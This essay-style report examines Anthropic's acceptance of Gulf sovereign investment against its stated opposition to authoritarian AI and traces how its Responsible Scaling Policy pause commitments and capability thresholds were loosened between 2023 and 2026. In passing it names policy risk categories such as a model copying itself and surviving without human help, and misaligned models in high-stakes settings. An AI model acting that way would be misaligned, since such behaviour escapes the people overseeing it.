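The 2025 criticism of the memo concerned a plan, but by June 2026 critics could point to actual investments. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasted a policy paper Anthropic had published in May with MGX's investment in the company's $65 billion round that same month. In the paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that the US and its allies had to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". It also described China's use of AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and control ethnic minorities.

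The Intercept bases its case on the UAE's human rights record. The country bans political parties and has no free press, and dissidents there face torture. The US State Department has cited credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention. Freedom House, a research organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 out of 100.

MGX has closer ties to state security than an ordinary sovereign fund because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also runs Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence work. He chairs G42 as well. The Intercept cites research by Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab that linked Tahnoun to the hacking and surveillance of the emirate's perceived enemies. One example is ToTok, a messaging app that The New York Times exposed in 2019 as an Emirati surveillance tool. A former G42 engineer told Wired that AI had analysed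 the app's calls and messages for anything the government considered suspicious. Anthropic's policy paper warns about this use of AI, which the chairman of one of the company's larger investors is accused of overseeing.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism come from "a cynical policy position" more than from sincere conviction. He generally supports restricting chip exports to China but suspects AI companies of invoking national security to avoid regulation.

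The memo gives some reason to doubt that Amodei is merely cynical. Someone who didn't care about authoritarian governments would have had little reason to tell his staff that the money would help dictators, or to refuse those governments datacentres that might have brought in more of it. Tokson's suspicion about regulation is also hard to square with Amodei's calls for legislation. The criticism of what Anthropic tells the public is stronger. The company had named MGX in its funding announcements, but its policy paper presented a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments without mentioning that one such government owned some of Anthropic's shares. The company could easily have added a sentence explaining why it considered the money safe.

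Anthropic could argue that China is different because it has its own frontier developers and is a military rival of the United States, while the UAE is an American partner. That would be a reasonable answer about the balance of power, but it wouldn't answer the complaint about human rights, since the UAE's partnership with the United States doesn't make Emirati dissidents any safer from their government's surveillance. Anthropic declined to comment on The Intercept's article, and MGX didn't respond.

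The Intercept also found internet records showing that MGX and G42 had set up their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools. Companies commonly add such records when they open business accounts, which suggests that both organisations are customers but doesn't show what they use Claude for. This access may deserve more attention than the shares, because a capable model is more useful to a security service than a 1.5% stake in the company that makes it. The memo's limits covered datacentres and chips and did not rule out selling Claude to Gulf institutions. Whether such customers can use Claude for surveillance depends on Anthropic's usage rules and how well it enforces them.

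The Intercept reasoned that MGX probably had a small stake and limited influence because it had bought in late. Later disclosures make the stake look larger and older, but they don't show that MGX has any influence over what Anthropic does.

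## Can a company oppose a practice for everyone and then take part in it?

A company can do this without being dishonest, as people often do. A shopkeeper may vote for a law that closes every shop on Sundays, then open on Sundays when the vote fails, because closing alone would only send her customers to other shops. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in July 2025, when he told Anthropic's staff that he wanted to raise money in the Gulf. The argument holds up well against its critics' usual charge of inconsistency. It is weaker on how much Anthropic gains from the money and how much influence the investors gain in return.

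### The argument step by step

Amodei made the argument in a few lines, so a reader has to supply some of the premises. A fair reconstruction has five:

1. The world would be better off if no frontier company took the money.
2. One company's refusal wouldn't stop the others, and only a rule that binds all of them would.
3. No such rule exists, and rivals are taking the money.
4. If Anthropic refuses while its rivals accept, it falls behind, which is worse for the world than if it accepts too.
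5. The influence that investors gain over Anthropic does less harm than falling behind would.

Anthropic may therefore take the money and still want the rule.

Few critics of the memo would dispute the first premise. The second is plausible, though a company can easily understate how much its own refusal matters. The third was true when Amodei wrote the memo, because the Abu Dhabi firm MGX had already backed OpenAI's Stargate project. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises and whether a company should judge its choices only by their results.

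### The argument in numbers

Suppose Anthropic rates each outcome by how good it is for the world. (If the ratings measured profit, the argument would still work, but it wouldn't justify anything.)

| | Rivals refuse the money | Rivals take it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses | 10 | 4 |
| Anthropic takes it | ? | 6 |

Suppose Anthropic rates a ban on Gulf investment for all AI companies at 10, a situation where it and its rivals all take the money at 6, and one where only its rivals take it at 4. While a ban is still possible, Anthropic should back it, because 10 is better than 6. Once the ban fails, Anthropic should take the money, because 6 is better than 4. Its values are the same in both cases, and only the available options have changed.

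The investor also gains influence over the company. If L is the harm from that influence, taking the money is worth 6 − L and refusing is still worth 4, so the argument fails once L exceeds 2. If L is 3, for example, taking the money is worth only 3.

L also makes the ban more attractive, because the ban is still worth 10 while the alternative is now worth less than 6. A company that worries about its investors' influence therefore has more reason to campaign for a ban after taking their money than before. If it campaigns less instead, that is a warning sign, although it may have decided that a ban has no chance.

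The value in the empty cell, where Anthropic takes the money and its rivals refuse, shows how reluctant the company is, though it doesn't affect the argument. If Anthropic rates that outcome at 8, it would happily keep to a voluntary agreement, because it rates everyone refusing at 10. If it rates it at 12, it would break any agreement that nobody enforced, and would want a ban only to bind everyone else. Both kinds of company can consistently support a ban, but only the first takes the money reluctantly. Anthropic could have shown that it was the first kind by publicly promising to refuse Gulf money for as long as its main rivals did. There is no public sign that it made such a promise, and by July 2025 the promise would have committed it to nothing. Anthropic did rule out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, which suggests real reluctance, but the refusal cost Anthropic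 little because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

### How large is L?

Formal power contributes almost nothing to L, since the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. The risk comes from the soft power that Amodei worried about in the memo.

That risk is hard to measure because it may be a small chance of a large concession. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Anthropic eventually agrees to train its models in a Gulf datacentre, and that this would do 30 units of harm. Then L is 1.5, and Anthropic should take the money. If the chance is 10%, L is 3 and it should refuse. More than sixteen months after the memo, there is no public sign of such a datacentre. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

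Anthropic's lobbying is further evidence. In December 2025, three months after Qatar's sovereign wealth fund first invested, the company's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked Congress for stringent controls on chips for China and urged the government not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 or similar chips there. Qatari money evidently hadn't silenced Anthropic on China, but this was an easy test because Qatar has no obvious reason to object. Anthropic's statements about datacentres in the Gulf are a harder test, and their language has become milder since the memo, though possibly for innocent reasons.

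Anthropic's defenders can point out that the Gulf stakes are small, but a small investment also brings a small benefit. The gap of 2 between taking the money and refusing it applies only if Gulf capital makes a real difference to whether Anthropic stays at the frontier. If a fund supplies a twentieth of the money needed to make that difference, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the gain from taking it is only 0.1, and L would have to be below that. MGX's part of the February 2026 round was probably an even smaller share, and other investors might well have supplied it instead.

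Anthropic's need for the money has also changed. It was a much smaller company when Amodei wrote the memo, but by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand. That cash had a use, since suppliers probably wouldn't have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that had no reserves. But the argument for accepting Gulf money was much stronger in the summer of 2025 than for the $65 billion round of May 2026.

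### Datacentres and money

Amodei's argument has a gap, because Anthropic had campaigned to keep large datacentres out of the Gulf, while the memo was about taking Gulf money. Anthropic is not known to have asked for a ban on Gulf investment in AI companies.

A company that opposes Gulf datacentres and builds none there has kept to its own position, which helps Anthropic against the charge of inconsistency. It hardly needs an argument about failed bans. In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, a lecture on rich people who believe in equality, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that bare logical consistency is easy to achieve, so what matters is whether someone's conduct fits the reasons behind their belief. Anthropic opposed the datacentres mainly because controlling the chips would give a government power. A shareholder with 1.5% of the company gets no such control, so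 Anthropic's conduct fits that reason well.

It fits Anthropic's other stated reasons less well. In its May 2026 policy paper, the company also objects to governments using AI for censorship and repression. Someone who objects to that has some reason not to make an authoritarian government richer, wherever the chips are.

The gap also hurts Anthropic's case. It can't justify taking the money by saying that its proposed ban failed, because that ban covered something else. The shopkeeper who lost the vote on Sunday opening can open on Sundays, but losing doesn't entitle her to sell fireworks. Anthropic must also argue that the failure of the datacentre limits gave its rivals an advantage that only more capital could offset. That may well be true, but it is a claim about competition and needs its own evidence.

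The argument would permit too much if it were applied to the practice Anthropic did campaign against. The United States allowed large datacentres in the Gulf, and OpenAI and its partners are building one, so by the memo's reasoning Anthropic could build one too. Amodei refused to. He must have thought that handing over control of hardware would do more harm than falling behind, or in the terms of the example, that L for a datacentre is well above 2. So the failure of a ban can't settle whether to join in. Amodei compared the harms in each case, and the argument about bans only shows why his conclusion isn't hypocritical.

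### Does each exception feed the race?

Amodei complained of a race to the bottom, but a critic can reply that such a race is made up entirely of companies reluctantly making exceptions for themselves. If each company joins because the others have, none is left to show that a company can refuse.

To include this in the example, suppose that refusing gives the ban a chance p of being revived and that accepting gives it none. Refusing is then worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. Taking the money is worth 6 − L, so it is the better choice only if L is below 2 − 6p. If p is 10%, L has to be below 1.4. If p is above one in three, Anthropic should refuse even if the investors gain no influence.

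In July 2025, p was probably no more than a few per cent. The American and Emirati governments had both committed to Gulf datacentres, and Anthropic's refusal would have had little effect on either. It might have influenced other companies' staff and investors a little more, since Anthropic was the company best known for caution. Accepting also gave the Gulf funds another company competing for their money, which makes it easier for them to ask for concessions. This objection therefore lowers the limit on L somewhat, but probably doesn't defeat the argument.

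Rich egalitarians face a similar objection. Cohen (2000) lists their defences in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich*, including that private giving is a drop in the ocean and that enforcing justice is the state's job. He answers that an effect can be tiny compared with the whole problem and still matter a great deal. Rescuing twenty people from misery is important even if five million remain. This reply works less well against Anthropic, because the twenty people are better off whatever anyone else does, but if Anthropic refuses money that the fund then gives to a rival, nobody may be better off.

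The second defence is closer to Anthropic's position. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Cohen discusses, held that when a state fails to treat its citizens equally, they have a duty to try to change its policy, but not to do the state's job themselves. On this view, Anthropic should lobby for limits on everyone but needn't observe them alone. *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't be so Rich* replies that the standard arguments against giving one's money away would also remove the duty to work for just institutions. If it is pointless for one company to refuse alone, its lobbying may be pointless too. Anthropic can answer that one company's lobbying sometimes changes a law that then binds everyone, while its refusal binds nobody else. That is a good answer in general, but Anthropic's lobbying over the Gulf datacentres had failed.

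### Would the argument permit anything a rival does?

A company could use the same reasoning to justify skipping safety tests or selling surveillance tools once its competitors had done so. A defender could reply that the reasoning justifies only steps that do less harm than falling behind. Amodei's refusal to build in the Gulf shows that this condition can rule out some steps.

That reply is correct for any single step, but a series of steps can still end badly. Suppose that after everyone has taken the money, rivals go further and accept some control by their investors. If Anthropic matches them, the world is worth 3, and if it doesn't, the world is worth 1. Matching is better by 2, just as before. Each decision was right on its own terms, but the world's value has fallen from 10 to 6 to 3, and Anthropic has contributed at every stage, even though it sincerely regretted doing so.

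A company can guard against this by setting some limits in advance that don't depend on what its rivals do. The memo's limit on Gulf datacentres works this way, if Anthropic keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. Without such limits, the company has to judge each time whether the harm is small enough, and it has an interest in deciding that it is. Cohen begins his lecture with a passage from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* about Bulstrode, whose "desires had been stronger than his theoretic beliefs" and who gradually persuaded himself that the two agreed. Eliot didn't think he was a deliberate fraud, and a company's managers could reason the same way without being frauds.

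### Must Anthropic stay at the frontier?

The fourth premise depends on Anthropic's founding assumption that the world is better off with the company at the frontier, which safety advocates dispute. Someone who thinks that another well-funded competitor mainly speeds up a dangerous race might rate "everyone takes the money" at 3 and "only rivals do" at 4. Refusing is then better even if L is zero. Such critics reject one of Amodei's numbers rather than his logic. The memo couldn't have persuaded them, because it was written for people who had already chosen to work at Anthropic.

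The last defence Cohen considers in his lecture rests on a similar assumption. An egalitarian says she must keep her money to promote equality, since it lets her entertain influential people and run for office. Cohen thinks it would be dogmatic to dismiss this in every circumstance. He finds it more credible in the United States than in Britain because the rich have more influence over American politics. The credibility of Anthropic's version likewise depends on whether being at the frontier gives a company influence over safety that it couldn't get otherwise.

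Cohen also notices that this defence claims more than the others, most of which show only that giving the money away isn't required. If this one works, giving the money away would be wrong, because it would damage the cause. Amodei's argument likewise implies that refusing Gulf money would have been a mistake, not just a sacrifice that nobody could demand of Anthropic. Such a strong claim needs evidence that the money made a difference, and nobody has published any. Anthropic's case is also harder to defend than the egalitarian's in one respect, because Cohen was asking why people keep money they already have, while Anthropic sought more from people who might want something in return.

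Cohen gives more weight to the complaint that someone who gives when her peers don't puts herself and her children at a disadvantage. He thinks it has some substance, particularly for the children. A company can't use that defence, because it has no children and no claim to a comfortable life. Falling behind OpenAI matters morally only if it makes the world worse, so the argument returns to the fourth premise.

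### Is it wrong whatever others do?

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy has studied what people owe when others aren't doing their part. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposed that a duty to do good shouldn't become more demanding because fewer people comply with it. Under this principle, each person should do what is best, but needn't sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone complied. In *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, Murphy (2000) argued that it is unfair to make those who comply take on the share of those who don't.

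Suppose that by refusing Gulf money a company would lose 1 unit of its prospects if every company refused, but 5 if its rivals accepted. On Murphy's view, nobody can demand that it give up the extra 4. This gives Anthropic a partial defence against critics who think a safety company must refuse no matter how much it loses. But Anthropic must still give up the first unit, which it might do by accepting less Gulf money than it could get, or by campaigning for limits that its investors dislike. Some philosophers reject Murphy's cap and hold that people must also do the share that others leave undone, at least when somebody is in desperate need. *The limits of nonideal duties* defends Murphy against three common objections, but adds that fair shares may demand at least as much on behalf of third parties.

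Murphy's view wouldn't help Anthropic if taking the money is wrong in itself. People can share duties to do good, but under prohibitions such as the ban on killing, Murphy writes, "we are not in it together, but each on our own". Killing isn't permissible just because other people are doing it. If enriching a repressive state is wrong in this way, OpenAI's conduct and all the numbers in the example are irrelevant.

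The strict version of this objection is hard to accept because it would condemn anyone who buys petrol refined from Gulf oil, and almost every listed company, since state funds own shares in most of them. The funds would also have earned something on their money elsewhere, so Anthropic is responsible at most for the difference, though that difference is large. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported MGX's success while an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies, so the investment may have brought Abu Dhabi some standing as well as the paper gain of about $20 billion. Much of that gain, however, probably came from shares bought before the memo.

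A more convincing objection is the narrower one that a company shouldn't deal with the part of a state that carries out repression, even if it may deal with the rest. By that standard, MGX is harder to justify than Qatar's fund, because its chairman has a role in state security. The memo would have been better if it had distinguished between Gulf investors in this way.

### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and compromise

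Critics often fail to distinguish inconsistency from hypocrisy, or either from wrongdoing. A British argument about schools shows why they should. In 2003 Diane Abbott, a Labour politician opposed to private education, sent her son to an expensive private school. She had often criticised Labour colleagues for avoiding their local schools, and she called her own decision indefensible.

The political philosopher Adam Swift defended her anyway. In *How Not to Defend Private Schools*, he argues that people who would abolish private schools may "quite consistently, and defensibly" use them in some circumstances, such as when the available state schools are inadequate. He had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier book, according to Tes, a British education magazine. Amodei is in much the same position as a parent who uses a private school but would vote to abolish them all, since both are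 deciding how to act under the existing rules while wanting different rules for everyone.

In *Dianne Abbott is a hypocrite?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2003) summarises Swift as saying that Abbott looked like a hypocrite but might still have been justified. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, connect hypocrisy with making an unjustified exception of oneself, and argue that hypocrites therefore lose the standing to blame others for the same fault. If Abbott was right to choose a private school, so were colleagues in the same circumstances, and her mistake was blaming them.

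By this standard, Anthropic would be a hypocrite if it condemned OpenAI for taking Emirati investment and excused itself. Its best-known public criticism is of authoritarian governments and chip exports, and the memo's argument would excuse OpenAI's investors as much as Anthropic's. The public evidence therefore doesn't prove hypocrisy in this sense. Anthropic can still criticise OpenAI for the Abu Dhabi datacentre, because Anthropic has not done the same.

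Critics have a stronger case if they use a broader account of hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, Isserow and Klein (2017) describe hypocrites as people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority, which they can do in several ways. Anthropic weakens its authority by not mentioning its Emirati shareholder in a policy paper that warns against authoritarian AI, even if the investment was justified. The Intercept calls this a double standard and concludes that Anthropic is as ethically flexible as its competitors. That goes too far, because Anthropic's refusal of Gulf datacentres is a real difference, but any lobbyist for those datacentres can now make the same point to Congress. Anthropic should count that loss of persuasiveness, in addition to L, against taking the money.

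In *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, Brunero favours a wide-scope rule against hypocrisy, which forbids condemning a practice while engaging in it but does not specify which of the two a person must give up. The easiest way for Anthropic to satisfy this rule would be to say nothing more about Gulf governments. That silence would make the company less hypocritical but would also give its investors more influence, so an absence of hypocrisy is not a good sign on its own.

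Sincerity isn't enough to justify a compromise, which must also be the best option available and should go no further than the reason for it requires. According to Times Higher Education's *Primer in principles*, Swift thinks parents may seek a school that gives their child a fair chance, but not a better-than-fair one. By analogy, Anthropic could take enough Gulf money to keep up with rivals who already had it, but not enough to pull ahead of them. That plausibly covers the first Qatari investment in September 2025, but much less clearly the round of May 2026, when Anthropic was raising $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The analogy is imperfect because parents have special duties to their children, but if anything that difference should make the test stricter for a company.

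### The rule on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic tightened its rules on authoritarian states in the same week that it announced its first investment from Qatar. On 4 September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended Anthropic's ban on customers in places such as China to organisations controlled from those places, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, can no longer buy Claude. The other main countries affected are Russia, Iran and North Korea, all of which the United States classifies as adversaries (The Decoder, *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*).

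Anthropic's reason was that the law may compel companies under such control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers would prefer. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use Claude for military purposes, or to train competing models by distillation (teaching one model to imitate another). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) gives the same security reason for including the companies' overseas operations.

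An executive said the rule cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that meant $200 million to $300 million a year, it was about 4% to 7% of the company's 2025 revenue. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had such a rule. Anthropic gave up these sales without waiting for its rivals, so it does sometimes act alone, which matters for the memo's argument. But the rule also helped Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, so it is weaker evidence of principle than its cost suggests.

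Anthropic has a principled reason to treat customers and investors differently. A customer's owner can decide how the customer uses Claude, while a minority investor in Anthropic doesn't get the model and can't direct the company. Both policies depend on whether a foreign state gains control. MGX's stake clearly doesn't give it control, and Qatar's fund isn't known to have any either.

The 50% figure matters less than it seems to, because majority ownership is only one example of the control that the rule forbids. A state might control a company with 30% of the shares if it also lends the company money and appoints its managers. Anthropic was right to cover such cases. But if it recognises that customers can come under pressure from an owner without a majority stake, it should judge its own investors by how much it needs their next investment, as well as by how many votes they have.

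Control doesn't explain the whole policy, however. Anthropic would very likely refuse 1.5% from a Chinese state fund, even without votes or access to the model. If so, Anthropic also cares which state is investing, and the relevant difference is that China is an adversary of the United States while Qatar and the UAE are partners. That is a reasonable basis for a security policy, but it differs from opposing authoritarian governments as such.

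The difference is clearest among customers. Anthropic bars foreign subsidiaries of private Chinese companies because the Chinese state could compel them to cooperate with its intelligence services. MGX and G42 appear to use Claude, and the chairman of both runs Abu Dhabi's intelligence work, so the Emirati state would have little need to compel them. Anthropic's stated reason applies to these two companies at least as well as to many of the Chinese-owned companies it turned away, and Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why its rule doesn't cover them.

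## Did Anthropic loosen its safety commitments as it grew?

In 2025 Anthropic tightened its rules on Chinese-owned customers and gave up revenue to do so. It has since loosened the most important rule about its own models. In 2023 the company promised to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing.

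Competition could explain the change, and so could experience, if the old rule turned out to be a bad one. Anthropic might also say that its plan to stop was always conditional on others stopping too. Dated texts help to tell these explanations apart. If Anthropic learned from experience, it should have explained what went wrong, and if the condition was always there, it should appear in the early versions. Competition is the most likely cause where Anthropic added a clause about rivals, or changed a rule just before it would have held the company back.

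### What Anthropic said about pace

Anthropic held back the first Claude until March 2023, partly, it has said, to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT's release started one anyway in November 2022. The delay may well have lost Anthropic the lead in consumer chatbots, so it is good evidence that the founders' early caution was real.

A month after Claude's release, TechCrunch reported on a deck Anthropic was showing investors. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. In *Core views*, published that March, Anthropic had said it didn't wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The two statements are compatible if other companies were about to build such models anyway, but the deck put much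 more emphasis on competition.

The supposed promise to release only second-best models isn't in the first Responsible Scaling Policy either. In that policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote of more dangerous future models that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make them safe to use. Six months later, it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Anyone who had seen the investor deck had little reason to expect the company to stay in second place.

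People's memories of what they heard are still evidence, particularly when several people remember the same thing, but people easily misremember "we would rather not" as "we won't". The published plan on pace was conditional from early on, though Anthropic's leaders probably let some people believe in a promise that they never put in writing.

At least one critic recalls raising this with Anthropic employees and being told that any promise about the frontier had been vague, but that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment outsiders should hold the company to. The policy is therefore a better test of whether Anthropic loosened its commitments than anyone's memory of what it promised.

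### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level had its own requirements for protecting a model from theft and for releasing it.

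The policy also called for Anthropic to test a model often enough to stop in time, after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from real danger, so a model that narrowly passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be within the sixfold margin.

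If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". During a pause, customers would keep the models they already had.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI, also says the earlier policy contained a commitment to pause.

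The rules had one exception for the behaviour of others. Anthropic could imagine loosening them substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. The company clearly did not mean an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards. In a footnote on how to measure risk, it wrote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It rejected such comparisons because they would lead to a race to the bottom.

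That footnote is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pause had always depended on rivals. The policy was open to revision from the start, as Anthropic repeatedly said, but that is different from a commitment that lapses when a competitor misbehaves.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Much of the first big revision, in October 2024, looks like an honest attempt to learn from experience. Anthropic published a list of small failures under the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques from others, and found that it couldn't confidently estimate the sixfold margin. The new policy dropped the fixed margin and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. These changes gave Anthropic more freedom, but the company disclosed what had gone wrong,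 and the longer interval gives it little advantage over OpenAI.

Anthropic retained a narrower version of its promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that if a model in training matches the capabilities of one that needs stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If temporary safeguards weren't good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a released model or delete a model it couldn't protect. These are severe measures for a company to commit to, though Anthropic expected to need them rarely.

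Two other changes are harder to explain as lessons from experience. Anthropic dropped its pledge to manage its finances to allow for a pause. It also added a footnote on what it might do if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

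The 2023 exception required something like a rogue state, but after October 2024 a careless competitor was enough. The October 2024 policy is the first version in which the safeguards depend on what commercial rivals do. Anthropic's changelog, which lists the changes the company considered most notable, includes neither the new footnote nor the removal of the financial pledge. The new exception is evidence that competition led Anthropic to loosen its policy. It is weaker evidence that money corrupted the policy, because nearly all of Anthropic's growth and its computing contracts came later.

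The changes of 2025 were smaller but awkwardly timed, because they came shortly before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. On 31 March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and it kept part of the commitment's substance by adding new thresholds in the same update. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

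Anthropic's reason for the May change is sensible but incomplete. The weapons risk it was worried about came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which a few dishonest employees wouldn't affect much. But Anthropic could have noticed this at any time in the previous year, and it did so the week before the standard took effect. Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover whether it could have met the older standard by 22 May, so it is unclear whether the change was a minor correction or a rule rewritten to avoid delaying a product.

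### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and has amended the new version four times since. The latest version found for this report, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | "We will pause training" until the security standard is in place | Will delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe; otherwise "would strongly consider pausing" |
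| A rival is careless | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency | "Might decide to lower" its own safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Money for a pause | Will plan its finances to support one | No pledge | No pledge |
| Public account of the risks | Test results where possible | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A full report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its first version from February, openly acknowledges the reversal. It says that the old policy had bound the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In 2023 the company had used the word "unilaterally" to recommend its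 policy to the British government.

Anthropic defends the change by applying the Gulf memo's argument to safety rules: if one company stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace. That may be correct, but Anthropic also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it wasn't responding to a pause that had gone badly.

An appendix lists what Anthropic still commits to do. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could transform AI research) and it is clear that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they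 are. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and only one of the rivals is careful. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the first commitment doesn't apply. One competitor can't show that its model is safe, so the second doesn't apply either. The third may require Anthropic to copy the careful rival's methods, but it doesn't require a delay. The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to stop in a close race with one reckless competitor, the kind of race that people who worry about AI have most often described.

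After readers raised the point, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The phrase "would strongly consider pausing" comes from that clarification. The company said it had always had this freedom, which is true because no policy could forbid it to pause. But the freedom is worth much less to outsiders than a duty to pause would be, because they can't hold the company to it.

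Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years of learning what worked and what didn't, and some of it plainly was. By the company's account, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy had led Anthropic to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced frameworks of their own, which California and New York then drew on in legislation. But the policy hadn't produced agreement about how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology. Fixed levels with fixed lists of controls work badly if nobody can agree whether a model has crossed a line, and it is reasonable to ask for a well-argued case for safety instead.

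That lesson explains why Anthropic replaced the levels with a new kind of test, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on competitors. The company could have replaced the lists with a simple rule to delay whenever it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The appendix contains that rule but applies it only when Anthropic is ahead, a restriction that only competition explains.

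Anthropic more or less agreed. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had changed some requirements before when they became inconvenient. He concludes that it is "basically giving up on hard commitments", and the texts support him on the pause.

It is unclear what kind of competitive worry Anthropic had. It may have feared losing customers, or it may have believed that stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, and the same clause would serve either purpose. The best test would come if Anthropic were clearly ahead with a dangerous model. The policy would then require it to delay, which would cost it money without handing the lead to a careless competitor.

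### Moving thresholds

A company can also weaken a commitment by moving the point at which it applies. Under the October 2024 policy, a model crossed the threshold for AI research if it could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level mark, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy dropped the entry-level test. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

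This looks like Anthropic raising the threshold as its models approached it, but the practical effect was smaller than it seems. Crossing the old threshold mainly required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own aims, and it had just published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway. The new policy also has a separate category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which can apply much earlier.

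Anthropic's July revision settled a difficult point in the company's favour. Suppose models usually become nine times as capable each year, by some overall measure. This year other sources of progress slow down, so that models would have become only three times as capable without AI's help, but AI systems doing research bring the improvement back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement would otherwise have taken two years. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before and gives no strong reason to expect an explosion. That is a defensible way to define an explosion, but it means that AI could be doing half the work of improving AI without triggering the strictest part of the policy.

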